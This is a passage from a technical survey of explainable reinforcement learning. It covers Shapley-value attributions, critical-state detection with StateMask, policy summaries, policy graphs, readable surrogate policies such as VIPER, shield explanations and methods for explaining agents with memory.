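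Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the idea with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties have a majority, so all three have a Shapley value of one third. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other way of dividing the credit meets four conditions:

- The credits add up to the whole difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
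- Players who always contribute equally get equal credit.
- A player who never changes the result gets none.
- If two games are added together, so are their credits.

The proof guarantees a unique answer once v is fixed, but someone still has to decide what v(C) means for an agent, because a policy gives an action only for a complete state.

A policy has two inputs, x and y, and goes right only if x = 1. In the states the agent visits, x and y are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The agent is at (1, 1) and goes right. How much did each input contribute?

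One approach fills in a missing feature from visited states that match the known features. If the agent knows only that y = 1, every matching state has x = 1, so it would go right with probability 1. The other approach fills in each missing feature independently of the known ones. Then x is 1 half the time, so the agent would go right with probability 0.5.

| What the agent knows | Probability of going right, filling in from matching visited states | Probability of going right, filling in independently |
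|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only y = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders, so the Shapley value is the average of two changes. With matching states:

φ_x = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25
φ_y = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

With independent values:

φ_x = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
φ_y = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

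Both calculations use the same network and state. The only change is the assumption about whether x and y can differ in the environment.

The independent version correctly reports that the network ignores y, but its result depends on what the agent would do at (0, 1), a state it never visits. Here the rule determines that action, but a neural network trained only on (0, 0) and (1, 1) might do anything there. This is why Beechey and colleagues prefer matching states. However, their method can't show which of the two inputs the network uses. A different network that used only y would behave identically in every visited state, and the method would again credit x and y with 0.25 each. Its explanation describes which information goes along with the agent's actions.

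The credits also depend on how often the agent visits each state. If it is at (1, 1) only 10% of the time, the probability with no values known is 0.1. The credits at (1, 1) then become 0.45 each with matching states, or 0.9 and 0 with independent values. The credit for x in this one decision has been 0.25, 0.45, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the environment and the method.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

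Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. It applies the same formula to three targets, each with its own v(C):

- For *behaviour*, v(C) is the probability of an action when the agent knows only the features in C.
- For *outcomes*, it is the expected return if the agent acts on only those features whenever it is in the state in question, and on all of them everywhere else.
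- For *predictions*, it is the best estimate of the return that someone could make from those features, while the agent itself still sees everything.

They illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. Both turnings lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Each move costs 1 and arriving earns 10, so the expected return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The sign's direction and distance always get equal credit, because either one is enough to identify the junction. These are the credits for each:

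| | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Outcome (return) | Prediction (estimated return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the car turns but not its return, because both routes are equally good. At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn the wrong way half the time, and its expected return would fall from 9 to 4. The two features share the difference of 5.

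The predictions work differently. Someone who can't see the sign would estimate the return as 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Seeing the first sign lowers this estimate by 0.5, so both features get negative credit. An observer learns from the sign that the car still has a long way to go, but the sign itself doesn't reduce the car's return.

Beechey and colleagues give a more extreme case from noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is zero in every position. In one position, the agent must block a line that the opponent is about to complete. The prediction credits are zero for all nine squares, because no square changes the estimate. The outcome credits are highest for the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block the line and lose.

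Several earlier papers applied SHAP to an agent's value function. This explains the agent's value estimate, and in noughts and crosses it would have left out the two marks that mattered most. The second map that Greydanus and colleagues make also explains the value estimate. A bright region in this map affects the estimate, but hiding that region from the agent might not change the return.

Outcome credits also have a narrow meaning, because the agent loses information in only one state and has no chance to learn to do without it. They don't show what would happen if a sensor failed for the whole journey.

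### What SVERL needs from the environment

Beechey and colleagues describe SVERL as free of assumptions about models, dynamics or the structure of the environment. None of its definitions contains the transition function, but all three targets need the visited-state distribution. For behaviour, the full definition is

v(C) = Σ_{s′} p^π(s′ | s_C) π(s′, a)

where p^π(s′ | s_C) is the probability that the agent is in state s′, given the known features s_C. Like the visited-state distribution itself, this probability depends on the dynamics.

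An explainer can estimate the agent's average action probability over states that share the revealed feature values, either by running the agent or from records of its behaviour, but the records must contain enough of these states. When there are many features, the only match is often the state being explained. The average is then the agent's action probability in that state, so the features that are still hidden seem to add nothing, however much the network relies on them.

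Explaining outcomes requires more information. To calculate the return of a car that can't read the second sign, we need to know what happens when it turns right there. The trained car never does this, so its records don't show the result. Beechey and colleagues could calculate most of their examples exactly because they had the dynamics and rewards of small games. For a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, they estimated the outcomes from new runs. They describe this game as close to the limit for exact Shapley values, since 16 features have 65,536 combinations.

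Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace these calculations with neural networks. Their method, FastSVERL, uses three of them to explain outcomes:

1. The first network sees a state with some features hidden and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Many states look the same with those features hidden, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is the v(C) for behaviour.
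2. The second estimates the return when the agent uses these averaged probabilities in one state and its normal policy elsewhere.
3. The third learns to output the Shapley values directly, so that nobody has to add up every combination for each new state.

FastSVERL was tested on a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where the true answers could be calculated. The mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01. That still allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which would matter for a credit of 0.25. Errors also carried over from one network to the next.

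The second network can learn from new runs or from experience the agent collected in training. Training experience gave faster results, and it may include early mistakes such as driving off the map. But it works only if it covers the states an agent with hidden features would reach. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the first network on old experience, they gave more weight to actions the final policy favours. This reduced the error, but not as much as using data from the final policy did.

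Training also converged on the largest version of Mastermind, which had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but nobody can calculate the true Shapley values for comparison. The third network's low training error shows that it fits the first network's output, including any mistakes. Beechey and Şimşek also tried leaving out the first network and drawing one matching visited state at random each time. In the small game, this halved the training time and made the Shapley values more accurate. It also shows that the method depends on the environment, because someone has to supply the matching states.

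### Finding the moments that mattered

All these methods explain a choice at one moment. For an episode of several hundred steps, a reader may first want to know which moments decided the outcome. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) finds them by making the agent act at random at some steps and ruling out those where this doesn't worsen the outcome.

They train a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent takes its usual action. If it outputs 1, a random different action replaces it. The mask learns to minimise

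|η(π) − η(π̄)|

where η is the expected return, π̄ is the original agent and π is the agent with the mask. Never interfering would be a perfect solution, so the mask also gets a bonus for replacing more actions. After training, a step counts as important if the mask is unlikely to replace the agent's action there. In Pong, the mask leaves the agent alone when the ball is approaching its paddle and interferes when the ball is flying away.

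The mask is designed to match the original agent's return, not maximise it. This matters for agents that play badly, because replacing their actions with random ones can improve their results. A mask that maximised the return would replace the agent's worst mistakes and so mark those moments as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues found that such a mask gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents.

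StateMask doesn't need the agent's weights or Q-values, only its observations and the actions it returns when queried. It does need an environment to run in, because in every round of training the masked agent continues from wherever the random actions have taken it, and recordings of the original agent don't show what happens there. A simulator that only steps forward is enough. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that random actions may not be feasible in safety-critical settings, but argue that developers usually need a simulator to train such an agent anyway. That argument doesn't apply to a treatment policy learned from hospital records rather than in a simulator.

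In ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most, so the steps that the mask replaced made little difference as a group. This doesn't establish that the remaining steps were important, since a mask that rarely interfered would change returns even less. Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence by attacking the agent at the 10% of steps that the mask ranks highest. In Pong this cut its win rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for the best of three other ranking methods. In Connect 4 it cut the win rate by 35 points, compared with 33. Resuming training from the critical steps also raised win rates by 0.5 to 2.4 points in four games. *RICE* (2024) later made similar use of StateMask's scores to help agents whose training had stalled.

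Because the mask considers only the total return, important moments can cancel out. If a random action at step 10 loses 5 points and another at step 30 avoids a mistake and gains 5, the mask can replace both actions and mark neither step as important. Cheng and colleagues mention this limitation. Moments can also be redundant, as the two warning lights were. Suppose a car avoids a crash if it brakes at either step 10 or step 11. The mask needs to preserve only one of these actions, and which one may depend on chance in training. The explanation could then mark step 10 as critical and step 11 as unimportant, even though they were equally important.

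*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) looks for critical moments without a simulator. It trains a network to predict an episode's return from a recording, then searches for the frames that the prediction depends on. This avoids random actions, but it explains a prediction, so it carries the same risk as explaining a value estimate. For example, a frame that shows the final score would be an excellent predictor of the return, even if nothing the agent did at that moment affected the return.

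## Summarising a policy or replacing it with a readable one

StateMask can find the moments that decided an episode, but someone who has to approve an agent for use needs to know how it behaves in general. They can watch a selection of its behaviour, which shows what the agent did but leaves most of it out. Or they can read a simpler policy that stands in for the network and gives an action for every state, though the agent might choose a different one.

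### Picking the moments worth watching

Most of what an agent does is routine, so watching it for hours teaches a person little. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments when the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own Q-values. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, moving up from s₁ takes the agent through the worthless exit, so I(s₁) = 0.81 − 0 = 0.81. A wrong move in s₂ or s₃ only delays the agent, so I(s₂) = 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 and I(s₃) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A summary with room for one moment would show the agent in s₁.

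HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through 50 games of Ms. Pacman, picks the five most important states and makes a 40-step clip around each. These clips could all show similar escapes from a ghost, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This lets a less important clip stay if it shows something different. People were more accurate at judging which of two agents played better after watching either kind of summary than after watching random clips.

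The method needs the agent's Q-values and a simulator that steps forward, and the Q-values are its weak point. Suppose a car could steer into a barrier at any moment, for a penalty of 100. Every state then has an importance of about 100, even if all the reasonable actions are equally good. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem, and also that a poor agent may not recognise important states. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous gives similar values to every move near one, so its summary may leave out the encounters that would reveal this flaw.

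*I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that agents of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike in the states with the largest gaps in Q-values. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects moments using more than this gap, to show an agent's limitations as well as its best play.

### Searching the recordings

A user who already has a suspicion about the agent may prefer to choose the clips. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users describe with menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The menus contain *predicates*, statements that are true or false of a state, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". An expert writes a small function for each predicate to check whether it is true.

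The system turns the request into a formula of temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. A user might want clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, gets clear of it at some point and ends in lane 4:

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4

F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". The program reads a recording forwards until it reaches the end of a match, then backwards to find the beginning.

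Amitai and colleagues noticed that their Frogger agent sometimes jumps backwards for no apparent reason. Their query system lets a user retrieve every clip in which the agent does this while the road ahead is clear, and look for what the clips have in common. In a debugging task, people did better with this system than with a fixed summary. It requires recorded runs and functions for the predicates used in queries, but no Q-values, network weights or dynamics.

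A search of recorded episodes that finds no case of a behaviour does not rule the behaviour out. If the search covered 1,000 independent episodes, the behaviour could still occur in up to about 0.3% of episodes, at 95% confidence. The recordings also do not cover situations the agent has not yet met.

### Policy graphs

Predicates can also turn recordings into a map of the agent's behaviour. A *policy graph* treats all states with the same true predicates as one node, and counts what the agent did there and where it ended up:

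P(s′, a | s) = count(s, a, s′) / count(s)

If the agent stood at the serving counter with soup 50 times and served it 45 times, the graph gives serving a probability of 0.9. These counts include the environment's responses, so a policy graph contains a rough model of its dynamics, limited to the actions the agent took.

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, use such graphs to answer questions about an agent's aims. The user first guesses a *desire*, which consists of a condition and an action, such as serving soup when holding it at the counter. The agent's *intention* in state s is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire d:

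I_d(s) = Σ_p P(p) · P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum covers every path p from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire, and a_d is the action that fulfils it. If the only path to the counter has a probability of 0.8 and the agent serves the soup there with probability 0.9, the intention is 0.72. The user also sets a threshold. At 0.5, the explanation is that the agent intends to serve soup, and at 0.8 there is no explanation. A lower threshold explains more of the behaviour, but more of the intentions go unfulfilled.

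In the cooking game Overcooked, one agent's graph gave an intention of 0.82 to serve soup and a plan for doing it: pick up the soup, go right, go down and hand it over. A graph can also show that a guess about an agent is wrong. In one kitchen, another agent never served soup, even when it could.

The calculation assumes that the predicates record everything that affects the agent's next move. Suppose an agent holding soup always serves it after arriving from the left and never does after arriving from the right. If the two directions are equally common and the predicates leave them out, the graph gives an intention to serve of 0.5 in every case, although the correct value is 1 for the left and 0 for the right.

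Grouping can even hide the one decision that affects the reward. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent at a traffic light that earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. The light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it goes left, down or right at random. Consider two graphs with two nodes each:

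| Grouping | What the graph shows about green | Uncertainty about the agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Red with yellow, green alone | The agent always goes up | 1.15 bits |
| Yellow with green, red alone | The agent goes up 9% of the time | 0.95 bits |

Researchers often prefer graphs that leave less uncertainty about the next action. Here, that preference would lead them to choose the graph that doesn't show how the agent earns its reward. Checking the graph against a desire, such as going up on green, would reveal the problem.

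### VIPER: a decision tree that learns from its own mistakes

A surrogate policy replaces the agent's network with a readable model that imitates it. Half of the 34 works on surrogate policies that Saulières lists use decision trees, in which a series of yes/no questions about the state leads to an action.

The obvious way to make a readable policy is to record the agent and fit a decision tree to the recordings, but the tree may then fail in situations the agent never entered. If the agent always keeps its car in the middle of the road, the recordings contain no examples of how to steer back from the edge. Once a small error by the tree takes the car there, the tree may make a larger one.

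VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, deals with this by letting the tree drive:

1. Run the original policy, record the states and its actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree in the environment and record the states that it reaches.
3. Label each of these states with the action that the original policy would have taken there, and add them to the data.
4. Weight each state by how costly a mistake would be.
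5. Fit a new tree to the weighted data and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) is that highest value, so w(s) equals the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. Suppose 95 recorded states are on an empty road, with a weight of 0.1 each, and 5 are near a pedestrian, with a weight of 10 each. If all states counted equally, a tree too small to handle both situations would make the fewest errors by getting the 95 right. With the weights, errors on the empty road add at most 9.5 to the weighted total and errors near the pedestrian add up to 50, so training favours a tree that gets the 5 right.

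VIPER shares the weaknesses of that score, since it relies on the same Q-values. It also requires an environment in which the tree can safely make mistakes. Nobody could use it on the sepsis policy without a simulator, because finding out which states the tree reaches would mean letting it treat patients.

### Two surrogates from 2026

Some policies have continuous outputs, such as the force on a motor, which a small tree can only approximate in steps. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into Voronoi cells and fits one linear function to each. Each cell contains the states closer to its centre than to any other. The method starts with one cell and 100 recorded episodes. It then uses the critic, the agent's own value network, to find states where the linear function's actions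 have low values, and adds cells there.

The averages over 20 runs were:

| Task | Return of the original | Return with critic-placed cells | Return with randomly placed cells | Critic-placed cells | Randomly placed cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
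| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic mainly makes the surrogate smaller. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb out of a valley, one run needed only three cells. The function for the cell near the bottom was

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

where x is the car's position, v its velocity and F the force. At x = −0.573 the force is −0.51 when the car is standing still, so it pushes left, away from its goal. Once the car is rolling right at 0.02, the force is +0.29. Anyone can see the strategy in these numbers: back up the left slope first, then use the momentum.

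On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, the surrogate earns 28% less than the original agent, and with 24 inputs and 4 outputs, its 117 cells contain about 11,700 numbers. The lower return may be partly due to the training data, which come only from the original agent and so include none of the surrogate's own mistakes. The method also looks for actions with low values, whether or not a better action is available. It can therefore add cells that don't help in states where the robot is about to fall whatever it does, which VIPER's weighting would avoid.

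Deproost and colleagues report returns but no score for how closely the actions match. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) report such a score but not returns. Inductive logic programming searches for the shortest set of if–then rules that fits a set of examples, which here are recorded states and actions. In one task, two agents fetch requested shelves in a warehouse. A typical rule is to go forward if the agent is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Another rule is just as easy to read but hard to make sense of: go forward if the agent is carrying a requested shelf and can see the other agent to the east.

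Veronese and colleagues measure the match with an *activation rate*. For each action a, this is

α(a) = (times the agent took a and the rules recommended it) / (times the agent took a)

For the warehouse rules as a whole, the rate rose from around 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so the rules miss most of what the agents do. Even this figure overstates the match, because the rate does not penalise rules for recommending an action in too many states. A rule to go forward in every state would score 100% for going forward. The rules for loading a shelf matched much better than those for moving. Veronese and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent can replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns, but has no substitute for loading.

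### What 99% agreement leaves open

A more common score is the share of steps on which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. As in the rollouts of a learned environment model, small errors add up. If a surrogate matches on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets through 100 steps without a mismatch is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Nearly two thirds of such episodes contain at least one action the agent would not have taken. Over 500 steps, the probability of a perfect match is below 1%.

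Errors are rarely independent, so surrogates that match the policy on 99% of steps can differ greatly. One might have a single mismatch in every 100-step episode, so that no episode matches from start to finish. Another might be wrong throughout one episode in a hundred and match the policy in all the others. Reporting the share of whole episodes that match would distinguish these cases.

The score also counts every step equally. If a car brakes on 1% of steps, a surrogate that never brakes but is otherwise perfect scores 99%. If researchers calculate the score on recordings of the agent, it doesn't measure how the surrogate behaves after its first mistake, which may take it to states the agent never visits. A better test, based on VIPER's procedure, would be to run the surrogate and compare its action at each step with the one the agent would have taken.

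Comparing a surrogate's return with the original policy's reveals mistakes that lower the return, but it can miss differences that don't, such as taking another route of equal length. A policy graph can also act as a surrogate by drawing its actions from the recorded frequencies. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found cases where such a surrogate earned more than the original policy, which they treat as a warning that the graph may have captured a different policy. Veronese and colleagues found that their rules kept changing after the agents' return had levelled off. They conclude that the policies were still changing, but rules that fit so loosely might also vary from one fit to the next even if the policies did not.

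A surrogate may match every action and earn the same return yet use different inputs from the policy. In the earlier example where x and y are always equal, a tree could split on y although the policy uses only x, and no visited state would reveal the mistake.

### Policies that are readable from the start

These gaps can't arise if the readable policy is the one that acts. Saulières counts 54 works that train such policies directly. Besides works on hierarchical policies, these include 12 that use rules, 10 that use decision trees, 4 that use equations and 3 that use programs. A surrogate can also replace the network it imitates. Once a developer deploys VIPER's tree, the tree has to perform well enough but no longer has to match the network.

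Trees are hard to train by the usual methods because a yes/no question has no useful gradient. Saulières describes how Silva and colleagues train a tree with gradual questions, which let a state go partly down both branches, and then convert it into an ordinary tree. The resulting trees performed well compared with a neural network. But the conversion can change some actions, so developers have to test the final tree rather than the one they trained.

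A tree of questions about single pixels would be useless for explaining an agent whose input is images. With a *concept layer*, one network instead turns the image into named quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead or whether a pedestrian is present, and a simple rule chooses the action from these alone. The reader can then see, for example, that the car brakes because the value for "pedestrian" is above 0.5.

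Critics object that readable policies perform worse. This happened in BipedalWalker, but Verma's driving program did better than its network in some respects, and a poor imitation doesn't prove that no readable policy could do well. Critics also object that readable policies can grow too large to follow, which is harder to answer. A person can read a tree with thousands of questions only one path at a time. Some researchers shorten their trees by using questions about weighted sums of features, but a question about a sum of ten features is difficult to interpret. Saulières mentions one such tree with 1.1% as many parameters as the original network, but a low parameter count is weak evidence that a person could follow the tree.

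The features may also be opaque. A concept layer doesn't show what in the image raised the value for "pedestrian", and that value can carry information its name doesn't suggest. If the network gives 0.6 for pedestrians in daylight and 0.9 for pedestrians at night, a rule that uses the exact number also depends on the time of day.

Reading a policy also does not reveal its consequences. A reader can understand the rule "brake if the obstacle is less than 5 metres away" without knowing whether 5 metres is enough to stop, which depends on the car's brakes and the road.

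### Making only the safety limits readable

Rieder and colleagues leave the agent's network as it is and use decision trees to explain the shield that blocks its dangerous actions. Their first tree sorts states into four categories:

- *safe*, where the risk of every action is acceptable
- *critical*, where only some actions are acceptable
- *dangerous*, where none is, and the shield allows only the least risky one
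- *unsafe*, where the accident has already happened.

For a critical or dangerous state, a second tree covers just the group of states that the first tree put together, and gives the actions that the shield allows there. This spares the reader one large tree for everything:

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first tree | Average nodes in a second tree |
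|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

On the three-lane road with variable speed, a reader needs about 100 nodes instead of 555. With fixed speed, splitting the tree saves nothing.

The first tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so the problem with 99% agreement doesn't arise. This is possible because Rieder and colleagues have explicit dynamics and a finite table to copy. They also supply predicates, such as the distance to the nearest car, without which the trees could be much larger. They use only tree size to measure how understandable the explanations are, and have not yet tested the explanations on users.

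They plan to make the trees more compact by concentrating on states the trained agent visits often. This would suit a reader who wants to follow the agent's normal driving. But a shield matters most in rare situations, and a tree built from frequent states could leave those out.

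## Explaining agents that have memory or see only part of the state

The decision trees and rules described so far choose an action from the current state alone. Many agents can't do this because their sensors miss part of the state, so they have to rely on memory. The explainer may not see the whole state either, and the likely mistakes depend on what information the agent and the explainer each lack.

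### Who sees what

An agent may see less than the explainer does. For example, when a car passes a parked van, the developer may see a pedestrian behind the van in the simulator, but the car's camera can't. If the car keeps its speed, the developer may conclude that it ignores pedestrians, although its input would have been the same without the pedestrian. A surrogate tree fitted to full simulator states may split on the pedestrian's position, because pedestrians tend to appear near crossings, where the car slows down. To avoid both errors, the explainer should explain the action only by inputs the agent received, and use the rest of the state only to predict what happens next.

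The explainer can also see less than the agent. Suppose the car brakes when the brake lights ahead come on, but the log contains only speeds and distances. The distance to the car ahead usually shrinks at about the same time, so an explanation based on the log will attribute the braking to the distance. When the distance doesn't shrink, the braking will look random. The same problem arises when an agent has memory but the explanation uses only its current observation.

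Sometimes neither the agent nor the explainer observes the full state. If the car's sensors don't detect ice and the log doesn't record it, any estimate of the stopping distance is an average over icy and dry roads, too short for icy roads and too long for dry ones. The agent's and the explainer's estimates of the effect of braking may match and both be wrong.

The sepsis policy described earlier is in this position, and its records may have the further problem, also mentioned earlier, that doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients. The effect can be large. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, doctors give a drug to 90% of these and 10% of the rest, and nobody records severity. The death rates might be:

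| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 40% | 5% | 36.5% |
| Without the drug | 50% | 10% | 14% |

The drug helps both groups, but in the records it appears to more than double the risk of death. Severity is a *hidden common cause*, which affects both the treatment and the outcome. A policy trained on these records may learn to withhold the drug, and an explainer who checks this choice against the same records will find it well supported.

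*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which recorded data give the right effect of an action. The model must take in the full state and the action, nothing unobserved may affect both the action and the outcome, and the data must cover the relevant actions and states. An agent's own logs can rule out hidden common causes even if part of the state is missing, as long as they contain everything the agent based its choice on. Ice would still affect the outcome, but it could influence the choice only through the recorded inputs. Logs that leave out the agent's memory don't rule out hidden common causes in this way.

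### The T-maze

The T-maze, which Bakker introduced in 2001, shows what goes wrong when an agent can't remember what it saw. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue tells it whether to turn left or right at the junction at the other end to reach the goal. The cue then disappears, and the junction looks the same in every episode. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. An agent that remembers the cue can always earn 1. An agent without memory succeeds half the time, whether it always turns left or picks a side at random.

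Suppose the agent with memory has just turned left, and an explainer uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the features of its current observation. The starting point is the average probability of a left turn over all visits to the junction, which is 0.5. The agent's observation is the same on every visit, so revealing it leaves the probability at 0.5:

Σ_i φ_i = v(F) − v(∅) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

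Revealing only some of the features also gives 0.5, so every feature gets zero credit. The cue completely determined the turn, but it is not in the list of features. If the explainer adds it, the cue gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the other features still get zero.

An agent without memory that always turns left also gets zeros, because its probability of turning left is 1 on every visit. The attributions are therefore identical for an agent that solves the maze and one that can't. A different starting point, such as the average probability over the episode, doesn't solve the problem. In an episode with ten moves forward and one turn, the average probability of a left turn is 0.5/11, or about 0.05, so the junction's appearance gets 0.45 credit. This correctly explains why the agent turns here and not earlier, but a right turn would get the same credit.

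Logs that begin at the junction are misleading too. Every left turn in them earns 1 and so does every right turn, so the direction appears not to matter. But an agent forced to turn left every time would earn 0.5 on average. The cue is a hidden common cause of the turn and the reward. An explainer with a simulator can discover this by changing the cue at the start and checking whether the agent turns the other way.

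An agent can succeed at a task that seems to need memory without having any. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a task in which the agent has to collect items of the same colour as a column in the room. An agent without memory learned to keep the column in sight, even when walls blocked the view from many angles. Knowing that an agent remembers a cue isn't always enough to explain its behaviour either, because the cue may no longer be valid. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) joins several T-mazes into a chain in which each new cue makes the last one invalid. An explainer could change one cue at a time in this chain to find out whether the agent follows the latest cue or is still affected by an old one.

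### Belief states

A *belief state*, the probability of each possible state given the agent's history, describes the present, unlike a belief map, which contains expected future visits. After action a and a new observation o′, the belief b changes to

b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Z

Here O(o′ | s′) is the probability of observing o′ in state s′, T describes the environment's dynamics, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

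*Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vending machine that beeps after each coin and serves coffee or tea when someone presses a button. After one coin, coffee and tea are equally likely. A second coin sets the machine to coffee with probability 0.9, whatever its previous setting, so the belief in coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A customer who wants coffee hears the same beep both times but has much better reason to press the button after the second. Calculating this belief requires knowing the machine's dynamics, including the 0.9 probability.

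Beliefs are attractive for explanations because they contain everything in the history that matters for acting optimally (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022, *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*). In the T-maze, the belief at the junction puts all the probability on one side, which determines the best turn. In the example of the car passing the van, the explanation might be that the car kept its speed because its belief gave a 2% chance of a hidden pedestrian.

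To give this explanation, someone has to list the possible states in terms people understand. They also need evidence that the agent's memory contains something like the 2% figure and that the agent's choice depends on it. A probability calculated from a model of the environment can't replace this evidence because the agent's own estimate may be different, as with the chance of falling into the trap.

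Researchers often assume that recurrent networks learn something close to beliefs. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026), for example, calls them implicit belief-state estimators. To test this idea, Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks by Q-learning and measured how much information their memory contained about the true belief. In a T-maze with a corridor of length 50, the agent can be in 51 places with either of two cues, so the maximum is log₂ 102, about 6.67 bits. The best agents reached around 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the highest possible return.

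These totals mostly measure information about position. The exact position accounts for log₂ 51, or about 5.67 bits, and the cue for only 1, so a network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the cue would still exceed 5 bits. Lambrechts and colleagues also found that information about variables irrelevant to the task decreased during training, which suggests that the memory keeps mainly what the agent needs. They did not test whether changing the memory would change the agent's actions, so the results don't establish that the agent used the information.

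Some designers make the agent's belief explicit. In *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), the policy reads an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty instead of an unlabelled memory. The explainer then knows which numbers are meant to represent the belief, but the number labelled "uncertainty" may be inaccurate, and checking it still requires the true belief. Agents based on language models often keep written memories. These look easier to interpret, but *Belief Memory* (2026) argues that existing systems store conclusions without their uncertainty. An explainer who reads "the user prefers tea" can't tell whether the agent inferred this from one order or fifty.

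### Turning memory into a finite-state machine

An explainer can also study the memory without assuming that it contains beliefs. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert a recurrent policy into a *Moore machine*, which has a finite number of states, each with a fixed action. The current state and the next observation together determine the next state. For the T-maze, such a machine needs two states for moving forward, one for each cue. At the junction, the same observation then leads from one state to "turn left" and from the other to "turn right".

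Their method has six steps:

1. Run the trained agent and record its memory and the features it extracts from each observation.
2. Train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the features, to compress each recording into a few units and then reconstruct it. Each unit can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both networks into the agent, so that its memory and features have to pass through these units.
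4. If the agent now performs worse, train it to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it again and record the transitions. Each distinct combination of memory units becomes a state, and each distinct combination of feature units becomes an observation symbol.
6. Merge states and symbols that are interchangeable.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on three small tasks for which they knew the correct machine. One needed no memory, one could be solved only by counting steps, and one needed both memory and observations. They tested four sizes of compression on each task, and the method found the exact minimal machine in 11 of the 12 cases.

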